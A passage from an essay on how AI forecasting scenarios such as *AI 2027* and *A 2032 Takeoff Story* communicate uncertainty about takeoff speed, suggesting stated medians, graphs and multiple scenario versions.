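The simplest remedy is for the author to say why the story stops and what they expect afterwards. In 2021 Kokotajlo explained why his story stopped. If he had added that his median for AGI was about three years after its last date, he would have corrected most of the false impression that the story's uneventful economy could give.

An author can also show a range of takeoff speeds beside the story. A box in the September 2027 section of *AI 2027* lists the dates of the four main milestones next to graphs of how long each transition might take. The graphs assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so they show uncertainty about the length of takeoff separately from uncertainty about when it starts. However, a reader has to get through most of the story's 2027 entries and open the box to see them. Putting the graphs beside the title would reach people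 who never finish the story.

Publishing several versions of a scenario takes much more work. CFG did it with its separate worlds, and Romeo Dean did it with the fast-takeoff branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. The two endings of *AI 2027* differ little in speed, because superintelligence arrives only four months later in one than in the other.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team wanted "a whole spread of different scenarios" so that readers wouldn't rely too much on one story. He expected the next to be set in about 2030, and perhaps another in 2035. The next one was instead *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments hold AI back. Readers who compare it with *AI 2027* see a slower future, but can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the technology and how much from the policy. About a million people visited the *AI 2027* site in its first few weeks, but the team didn't publish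 another full scenario for fifteen months.
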